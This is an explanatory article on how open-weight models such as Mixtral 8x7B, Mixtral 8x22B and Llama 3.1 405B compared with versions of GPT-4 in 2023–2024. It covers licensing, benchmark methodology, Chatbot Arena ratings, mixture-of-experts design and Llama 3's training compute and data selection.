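# How open-weight language models closed the gap to GPT-4 in 2024

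## What did it mean for an open-weight model to match GPT-4?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In March 2023 the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, which outscored every earlier language model on most standard tests. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, and people could use it only through ChatGPT or through an API, a paid connection between a customer's software and OpenAI's machines. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the French start-up Mistral AI instead published model files for others to download and run. Through most of 2023 none of those models came near GPT-4. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which its announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)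 reported quality comparable to GPT-4's on a wide range of tasks.

Claims that an open model matched GPT-4 are hard to check as they stand. OpenAI sold at least six models under the GPT-4 name, and Llama does not meet the definition of "open source". A model can also match another on exams and still be worse at the work people want from it.

### What a downloader gets

Meta published a set of weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines AI weights as the learned parameters that a model's architecture needs to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers, over trillions of tokens of text, until the model predicts the next token well. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has those files and the code to run them has the whole working model.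 OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld even their number, citing competition and safety.

An API customer sends a prompt and gets text back, but only for as long as the provider offers the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the models the company is retiring. OpenAI closed API access to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, and the last day for the June 2023 version is set for 23 October 2026. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4, or trained it further on their own examples, will lose their versions the same day. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has not accepted fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one before.

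People who download an open-weight model keep the files. They can run the model on their own machines without sending prompts anywhere else, train it further by any method on any data, examine its internal values as it runs, and share copies. For example, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, repackaged Llama 3.1 405B in a format that bundles the weights with the software to run them, and put it online with Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) attached.

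Outside groups sometimes improve on the developer's own version of an open-weight model. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, tuned Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023, for conversation to make Tulu 2. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 22 December 2023 ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Tulu 2 scored 1110 points, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 1077.

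### Open weights and open source

Having the weights makes all this possible, but the licence determines how much of it is legal. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change, sell and redistribute the work for any purpose if they keep the copyright and licence notices.

Meta wrote its own licence. It grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute Llama 3.1, with conditions:

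- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse.
- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must display the words "Built with Llama". If developers use Llama or its outputs to train another model and then distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama".
- An acceptable use policy excludes whole fields, among them military work, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure.
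- Meta may end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the files. Meta has no technical means of enforcing this.

Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped this ban for Llama 3.1 in July, according to the line-by-line comparison *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Developers could then legally distil the 405B model, passing on some of its ability by training a smaller model on answers it wrote. *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta's description of the smallest model in the family, lists distillation among the intended uses.

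The Open Source Initiative has objected to Meta's use of "open source" since Llama 2. The organisation's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* points out that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. Meta's licence does so through its user threshold and list of excluded fields. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeats the objection for the Llama 3 licences. Its complaint that Meta shuts out people in the European Union does not apply to Llama 3.1, whose licence has no such clause and names an Irish Meta company as the licensor for residents of the European Economic Area.

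On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 of its definition of open-source AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 3.1 falls short on both data and licence terms. Meta's paper gives the proportions of the training mix (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, the rest code and multilingual text) and describes the filtering, but nobody could rebuild the data from that description. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project, overstates the case when it reports that "nothing is known" about the data. Releasing weights under an Apache licence does not by itself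 meet the definition either, because the licence does not require the publisher to disclose data.

People still disagree about how much disclosure to require. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla argued in the Initiative's announcement that insisting on a standard no developer would meet could backfire. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition and listed data sharing among the questions still contentious. The term "open-weight" avoids this disagreement because it means only that people can download the weights. NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, used the term in its July 2024 policy advice.

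### Which GPT-4?

OpenAI told the successive GPT-4 models apart by date codes. "Original GPT-4" means the versions of March and June 2023.

| Version | Released | HumanEval score | End of API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 67.0% | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | June 2023 | – | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | November 2023 | – | March or October 2026 (OpenAI lists both) |
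| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | January 2024 | 86.6% | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) | April 2024 | – | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o (2024-05-13) | May 2024 | 90.2% | 23 October 2026 |

HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems. The 67.0% comes from OpenAI's March 2023 report, and the two later scores come from Meta's July 2024 paper. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 solved 142 problems, and the original solved about 110. Meta's table also gives a score of 68.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belongs to the generation before GPT-4. Measured against OpenAI's 67.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo would rank above GPT-4, as would Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 72.6% and is a fiftieth the size of the 405B model.

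The rise from 67.0% to 86.6% probably overstates how much OpenAI improved the product. OpenAI ran its 2023 benchmarks on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, while Meta's table compares finished chat models. The choice of version matters far less on other tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI reported 86.4% for the original model, and Meta's table lists 85.1% for the January 2024 version.

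Meta's paper is a little loose about which version of GPT-4 it compares with Llama. The text cites OpenAI's 2023 report for the comparison, but the main table scores the January 2024 version and GPT-4o, which is the harder comparison for Meta on coding. Llama can still be downloaded, but outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison in full without a special arrangement with OpenAI, because the January 2024 version is gone from the API.

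### What the tests ask

Six benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, carry most of the comparisons between open-weight models and GPT-4.

| Test | Task | What counts as correct | GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 report | GPT-4 Turbo (0125), Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | The right letter out of four | 86.4% | 85.1% |
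| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU, with more questions that need reasoning | The right letter out of as many as ten | – | 64.8% |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function from a description | The code passes a set of automatic checks | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | The right final number | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | The right final answer | – | 64.5% |
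| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard to answer by searching the web | The right letter out of four | – | 41.4% |

Each score is a percentage of correct answers, though the calculation varies slightly between tests. Meta averages MMLU scores across subjects, so a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many, but it weights every MMLU-Pro question equally. HumanEval scores are pass@1, meaning the model gets one attempt at each function. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and GPQA and nothing on the mathematics or coding tests, so 41.4% on GPQA is a much weaker result than it would be on GSM8K. The main benchmark table in OpenAI's 2023 report has no scores for MMLU-Pro, MATH or GPQA. When a developer compares its model with GPT-4 on one of those, the reader has to find out which version of GPT-4 was tested and who ran the test.

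A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the prompt is written. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts solved examples before the question, so "5-shot" MMLU means that five questions with answers precede the one being scored. "Zero-shot" means no examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, which helps most in arithmetic, where each step can build on the text of the previous one. Such settings can change a score substantially. Jiang and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B scored 53.6% on GSM8K with five examples, and 69.6% with eight examples and a majority vote over eight attempts.

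### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site's operators, a research group called LMSYS, then compute the ratings that best fit the record of votes, on the scale chess federations use for players. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected win rate of A against B is

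$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If two models have equal ratings, each has a predicted one-half chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. A model with a 400-point lead has a predicted 10/11 chance, or 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction.

Whether an open-weight model had "nearly caught GPT-4" in the eyes of users could depend entirely on the version of GPT-4. In the ranking of 22 December 2023, the March 2023 version had 1192 points and the chat version of Llama 2 70B had 1077. With a gap of 115 points, users would be expected to prefer Llama's answer about 34% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(115/400)) is about 0.34. Llama's expected share rises to 39% against the June 2023 version, which had 1158 points, and falls to 28% against GPT-4 Turbo, which had 1243. GPT-4 Turbo led the June version by 85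 points, slightly more than the June version's 81-point lead over Llama 2.

### Where open-weight models stood in late 2023

Before Mixtral appeared in December 2023, Llama 2 70B was the usual reference point among open-weight models. It scored 69.9% on MMLU in tests by Jiang and colleagues, while OpenAI reported 86.4% for the original GPT-4. The gap was wider on tests that required the model to write code or solve math problems. Llama 2 scored 29.3% on HumanEval, against 67.0% for GPT-4, and 53.6% on GSM8K, against 92.0%. Both models got five examples on GSM8K, but OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data. The best open-weight models were closer to GPT-4 in users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Tulu 2 and Yi-34B-Chat, the latter from the Chinese company 01.AI, both had ratings of 1110, which corresponds to an expected 43% of votes against the June 2023 version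 of GPT-4.

### Scores, preferences and work

"Matching GPT-4" can mean equal benchmark scores, equal standing with users, or equal usefulness in actual work, and a model can achieve one without the others. Llama 2 70B, for example, had already matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU, at 69.9% against 70.0%. But GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval in OpenAI's report, nearly 19 points more than Llama 2, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 2's chat version by 40 points on the Arena.

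User votes cover a wider range of prompts than a fixed exam, but the result depends on who votes and what they ask. OpenAI had human labellers compare GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts from its own customers, after filtering out short and very common ones, and they preferred GPT-4 on 70.2%. The Arena ratings of the March 2023 versions of the two models imply only about 62%. The two comparisons may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but easier prompts on the Arena would also shrink GPT-4's lead, because voters have less reason to prefer one answer when both are good. Automatic grading can even rank models in the opposite order from users. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored higher than the March version on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 itself grades, but lower on the Arena.

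There is no agreed score for how useful a model is at work, and a benchmark can be a poor substitute. GPT-4 wrote two thirds of the HumanEval functions correctly but solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile of human contestants. A firm thinking of replacing GPT-4 would also want to know how a model handles long documents, whether it accepts images (GPT-4 did, but Meta released Llama 3.1 for text only), what it costs, and where the data goes. If a hospital is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, an open-weight model a few points behind GPT-4 on benchmarks could be more useful to it.

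## How close did Mixtral come?

On 8 December 2023 Mistral AI posted a download link on Twitter with no explanation. The link led to 87 gigabytes of files (Willison 2023). Three days later the company explained that the files contained the weights of Mixtral 8x7B. The model matched GPT-3.5 on most standard tests and used fewer than a fifth as many weights per token as Llama 2 70B. It trailed every version of GPT-4, by a wide margin on exams and a smaller one in users' votes.

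### How a mixture of experts works

Mixtral is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token separately. Llama 2 70B is a dense model, so every token goes through the same feed-forward block in a given layer and uses all of the model's weights. Mixtral has eight feed-forward blocks in each layer, which Jiang and colleagues call experts, and each token goes through only two of them. A small component, the router, makes the choice:

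1. The token arrives as a list *x* of 4,096 numbers. The router multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights, *W_g*, to get eight scores, one for each expert.
2. The router keeps the two highest scores and replaces the other six with minus infinity.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score, so the six rejected experts get a share of exactly zero.
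4. The two chosen experts each process *x*, and the layer adds their outputs together, weighted by the shares.

As a formula, the output *y* of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{7} \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))_i \cdot \mathrm{SwiGLU}_i(x)$$

where SwiGLU_i(*x*) is the output of expert *i* (SwiGLU is the type of feed-forward block that Mistral AI used). Suppose the two highest scores are 2 and 1. Their shares are e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and 0.27, whatever the other six scores were. The software never has to run an expert whose share is zero, and that is the whole saving.

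The router chooses one of 28 possible pairs of experts for every token at every layer. "Expert" is a slightly misleading name, because nobody assigned the blocks any subjects. Mistral AI trained the experts and routers together on web text. Jiang and colleagues looked for specialisation in the trained model by counting how often the router chose each expert for different kinds of text. The counts were almost the same for arXiv preprints, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems had different counts, and the difference was small.

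The routing followed syntax more than topic, so there is no "biology expert" that a programmer could delete to save memory. Indentation in code, for instance, went to the same experts each time, most clearly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In a middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5% by chance.

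Google used a mixture of experts before Mistral AI did. Its GShard model put experts in every other layer, while Mixtral has them in all 32 of its layers. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the same approach for its much larger DeepSeek-V3.

### Why "8x7B" means 47 billion parameters

The name suggests eight models of 7 billion parameters each, or 56 billion in all. Mistral AI's announcement of 11 December 2023 gives 46.7 billion, of which 12.9 billion are active for any one token. Both numbers follow from the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues published. An expert consists of three matrices, each connecting the 4,096 numbers that represent a token to an inner list of 14,336 numbers:

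$$3 \times 4096 \times 14336 \approx 176 \text{ million parameters}$$

With 32 layers, the rest is multiplication and addition.

| Part of the model | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 × 8 × 176 million = 45.1 billion | 32 × 2 × 176 million = 11.3 billion |
| Attention | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
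| Total | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

Mixtral has the same layer dimensions as Mistral 7B, Mistral AI's dense model of September 2023, but it has eight copies of each feed-forward block. The experts share everything else, so the total is less than 56 billion parameters (8 × 7 billion). The routers add only about a million.

Arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, which is 12.9 billion for Mixtral and 70 billion for Llama 2. Adding more experts while still using two per token would make the model larger but keep the arithmetic nearly constant. Prices in December 2023 reflected how cheap Mixtral was to run. One hosting company charged $0.60 per million tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, according to Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*.

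The design reduces memory use much less than it reduces arithmetic. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 93 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold. Llama 2 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, so Mixtral needs only a third less memory than Llama 2, although it does about four fifths less arithmetic.

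Mistral AI's announcement also overstated Mixtral's efficiency by promising the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues mention overhead from routing and from loading several experts on one device, and they recommend the design for serving many requests at once. Raschka points out in *Mixture of experts* that the number of active parameters only approximates running cost, because the system also spends time scoring experts and moving tokens between them.

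### Test scores

Jiang and colleagues tested Mixtral and Llama 2 themselves. Most of their GPT-3.5 figures are the ones OpenAI published in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which also gives the original GPT-4's scores on the same tests.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 87.1% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
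| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 85.1% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 83.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, five examples | 53.6% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 92.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 49.8% | 52.2% | 60.7% | – |
| HumanEval | 29.3% | 48.1% | 40.2% | 67.0% |

Mixtral scores within a point and a half of GPT-3.5 on the first five tests. On the two coding tests, it leads by 8.5 points on MBPP and trails by 7.9 on HumanEval. Jiang and colleagues included MBPP in their comparison with GPT-3.5 but not HumanEval. They reported Mixtral's HumanEval score only in a comparison with the Llama models, all of which Mixtral beat.

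On MMLU, Mixtral was 15.8 points behind GPT-4, barely closer than Llama 2, which had been 16.5 behind. The gap shrank more in programming, from 37.7 points to 26.8 on HumanEval. Mixtral also doubled Llama 2's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 13.8% to 28.4%. On a French version of MMLU it scored 70.9%, up from Llama 2's 64.3%, with similar gains in German, Spanish and Italian. On GSM8K it was still 33.6 points behind GPT-4 with five examples, though a more generous test setting raised Mixtral's score to 74.4%.

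It is hard to say how much of this progress came from the mixture-of-experts design. Mistral AI also trained Mixtral on a much larger share of non-English text than it used for Mistral 7B, and it did not publish the number of training tokens.

Those scores are for the base model. Mistral AI also released a chat version, Mixtral Instruct, which it trained first on example answers to instructions and then on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. Mixtral Instruct scored 8.30 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.32, and the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 6.86.

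The 0.02-point difference between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo is meaningless. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many pairs among twenty leading models had scores whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This was true of 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench and 85.8% in Chatbot Arena votes. The gap of nearly 1.5 points between Mixtral and Llama 2 is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

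### An outside test

Akter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, tested Mixtral Instruct between 11 and 22 December 2023. They gave Mixtral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo identical prompts and published their code. Their scores are therefore easier to compare than those in the table above, whose columns come from different companies with different testing procedures.

On MMLU they confirmed Mistral AI's result. Mixtral scored 68.8%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%. Elsewhere GPT-3.5 Turbo was ahead, often by a lot:

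- On HumanEval, Mixtral solved 45.1% of the problems and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 74.4%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 76.8%.
- On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the scores were 60.8%, 71.0% and 83.9%, in the same order.
- On GSM8K they were 71.7%, 78.0% and 92.7%.
- On WebArena, where a model has to complete tasks by operating websites, Mixtral succeeded 1.4% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 8.9% and GPT-4 Turbo 14.9%.

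The scoring rules may account for some of Mixtral's deficit. When Akter and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on MMLU, Mixtral's score fell to 59.6% while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose to 70.1%. Their program recorded the answer as "C" whenever it could not find one in the model's text, so a correct answer phrased unexpectedly usually lost the point. That problem would not explain a 29-point gap on HumanEval, which scores code by whether it passes tests.

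Since its March 2023 report, OpenAI had also improved the version of GPT-3.5 it sold. Mixtral had caught up with GPT-3.5 in knowledge, but in code and multi-step work it was behind the version on sale in December 2023.

### What Arena users preferred

Mixtral did better in users' ratings than on exams. Jiang and colleagues reproduce the Chatbot Arena ranking of 22 December 2023, in which Mixtral Instruct had 1121 points, more than any other open-weight model. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying the Arena's rating formula to the difference in points.

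| Opponent | Rating | Mixtral's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1243 | 33% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 1192 | 40% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1158 | 45% |
| Claude 2.0 (Anthropic) | 1131 | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 1117 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 1111 | 51% |
| Tulu 2 70B and Yi-34B-Chat | 1110 | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 1077 | 56% |

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that these ratings count a tie as half a win, so 45% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 does not mean that users picked Mixtral outright in 45 of 100 contests.

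Jiang and colleagues conclude that Mixtral outperformed every version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Arena. But its lead was only four points after at most two weeks of voting, and ratings could move much further than that in the same time. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, rose from 1217 points in the table LMSYS published on 7 December to 1243 on 22 December. It is safer to treat Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo as tied.

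LMSYS was unsure why users rated the March version of GPT-4 so much higher than the June one. The March version had been off the site since the summer, so it had never been compared with the newer models, and the users or their prompts might have changed. LMSYS put it back online to collect new votes, and after the first 1,000 its performance held up.

The gap between two models also depends on how demanding the prompts are. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade Arena prompts from 0 to 7 by how many desirable features they had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for specialist knowledge. They then had it judge pairs of models on prompts of each grade. Mistral Large, a stronger model that Mistral AI released in 2024, beat Mixtral Instruct more often as the prompts became more demanding. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did the same against Llama 2 70B. Mixtral's 45% against GPT-4 is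 an average over a great many easy requests, so someone with hard questions should expect a wider gap.

Mixtral falls about halfway between Mistral 7B and the original GPT-4 on an index based on many benchmarks instead of votes. *Mixtral 8x7B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, lists scores of 103 for Mistral 7B, 113 for Mixtral and 122 for GPT-4.

### Mixtral 8x22B

Mistral AI had a better model than Mixtral in December 2023 but did not publish its weights. Willison noted at the time that the company's API offered Mixtral as "Mistral-small" alongside a closed "Mistral-medium", which Mistral AI claimed was competitive with GPT-4.

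The next large open-weight release came on 10 April 2024, again as a bare download link, this time to 281 gigabytes of files (Willison, 2024, *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*). A week later, Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024) presented the model, Mixtral 8x22B. It has 141 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active per token, both about three times the figures for 8x7B. It can take in about 64,000 tokens at once, twice as many as 8x7B, and has the same Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral AI called it more capable than any other open-weight model.

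Three months later, Meta included Mixtral 8x22B in the main comparison table of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the two GPT models Mixtral had closed.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 70.7% | 76.9% | 85.1% | 43% |
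| MMLU-Pro | 49.2% | 56.3% | 64.8% | 46% |
| HumanEval | 68.0% | 75.6% | 86.6% | 41% |
| GSM8K | 81.6% | 88.2% | 94.2% | 52% |
| MATH | 43.1% | 54.1% | 64.5% | 51% |
| GPQA | 30.8% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 24% |

Mixtral 8x22B closed about half the gap on mathematics and a little less on general knowledge and coding. It did worst on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions about the form of an answer, it scored 72.7%, barely above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69.9% and well below GPT-4 Turbo's 84.3%. On a stricter version of MBPP, it scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78.6% to 82.0%.

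The MMLU result is solid, since Microsoft's catalogue entry for the base model, *mistral-community-Mixtral-8x22B-v0-1*, lists 77.8% from a public leaderboard. The MATH result is less certain. Mistral AI reported 44.6% for the chat version, using a majority vote over four attempts, while Meta's table gives 54.1%, with the model reasoning step by step without examples.

Mixtral 8x22B still trailed the original GPT-4 by 9.5 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GSM8K. Its HumanEval score was 8.6 points higher than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023, which came from a base model. But GPT-4 Turbo, the version customers were using by then, scored 11 points higher than Mixtral on the same problems.

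## How were the Llama 3 models trained?

Meta trained Llama 3 with methods that other researchers had already published. For the largest model, it used about as much computing power as outsiders believe OpenAI used for GPT-4, and probably more. Meta released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) in April 2024. In July it released improved versions of both as Llama 3.1, along with the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters (405B). OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains enough numbers for outsiders to check much of Meta's account.

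### Training compute

Training a dense model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, run the token through the model. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total *C*, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

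Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Meta reports the same total and calls it almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. That ratio holds if Llama 2 70B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, as Meta's paper states. It drops to 45 using the 2 trillion tokens that Willison (2024) gives in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*.

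Hardware records provide a second check on the estimate of training compute. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for the 405B model. Meta measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each chip during the main phase of training. Multiplying the two gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17% more than the formula gives. Restarts and slower stretches could account for most of the difference.

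OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. If that is right, Meta used 1.8 times as much compute as OpenAI. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.6. The two runs took similar amounts of time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's at 90 to 100 days, and Meta's chip-hours are equivalent to running 16,384 chips for 78 days.

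Epoch AI also lists 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o, but it inferred both from the models' benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using these two figures as evidence that equal compute produced equal scores would also be circular.

### Two ways to size a model

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on fewer tokens or a small one on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best trade-off by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, and one of their three methods fitted the results to the formula

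$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. The compute budget fixes the product of *N* and *D*, so reducing one term increases the other, and the best model has the smallest sum.

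Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, whereas earlier research had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

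| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6*ND*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.8 trillion | 26 | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The 405B model has nearly twice the Chinchilla ratio, yet Meta describes its size as approximately compute-optimal. Meta had repeated the experiment on its own data, training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. At each budget it found the best split between size and data, and then fitted a curve for the best number of tokens:

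$$D^{*}(C) = 0.29 \times C^{0.53}$$

Meta extended the curve to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget in the experiment, and calculated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The published constants instead give about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would imply a model of about 600 billion parameters. Rounding explains only part of the discrepancy. Meta also found that the loss varied less around the optimum as budgets grew, so a somewhat larger or smaller model might have performed nearly as well.

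Meta deliberately trained the 8B and 70B models on far more data than was compute-optimal. In its April announcement, Meta (2024) put the Chinchilla-optimal amount for an 8B model at about 200 billion tokens, and it used 75 times that. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training compute. But a developer trains a model once and then pays to run it on every request, and an 8B model does about a ninth of the arithmetic per token that a 70B model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, without accounting for running costs.

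Using this strategy, Meta trained Llama 3 8B with almost the same amount of compute as Llama 2 70B. The July version of the 8B model scores 69.4% on MMLU, roughly equal to Llama 2 70B's 69.9%, at a ninth of the size.

Both small models were still improving at 15 trillion tokens, although each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, an April 2024 commentary, concluded that developers should train on all the data they have or fall behind their competitors.

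### Selecting 15 trillion tokens

Llama 3's training text runs to the end of 2023. In April 2024, Meta described the sources only as "publicly available". Much of the text came from the web, and most of the work of preparing it was deciding what to remove.

Meta first dropped sites with adult content or large amounts of personal information. It then extracted the text from each page with its own parser, designed to keep mathematics and code intact. To remove duplicates, it kept only the latest copy of the page at each web address, deleted documents that were nearly identical to others, and cut any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The last step removed menus and cookie warnings but also some good text that was common. Meta kept this step because models trained on the result did better in tests.

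Other rules removed documents full of repeated or garbled text. To judge quality, Meta wrote a description of what it wanted and used the chat version of Llama 2 to label whether sample pages met it. Running Llama 2 on the whole web would have taken too much compute, so Meta trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to score every document. Meta used similar classifiers to find pages with code or mathematical reasoning.

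To choose the proportions of its training data, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mix, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and tried the most promising mix on a larger model. It also cut back on subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The final mix was 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% text in languages other than English.

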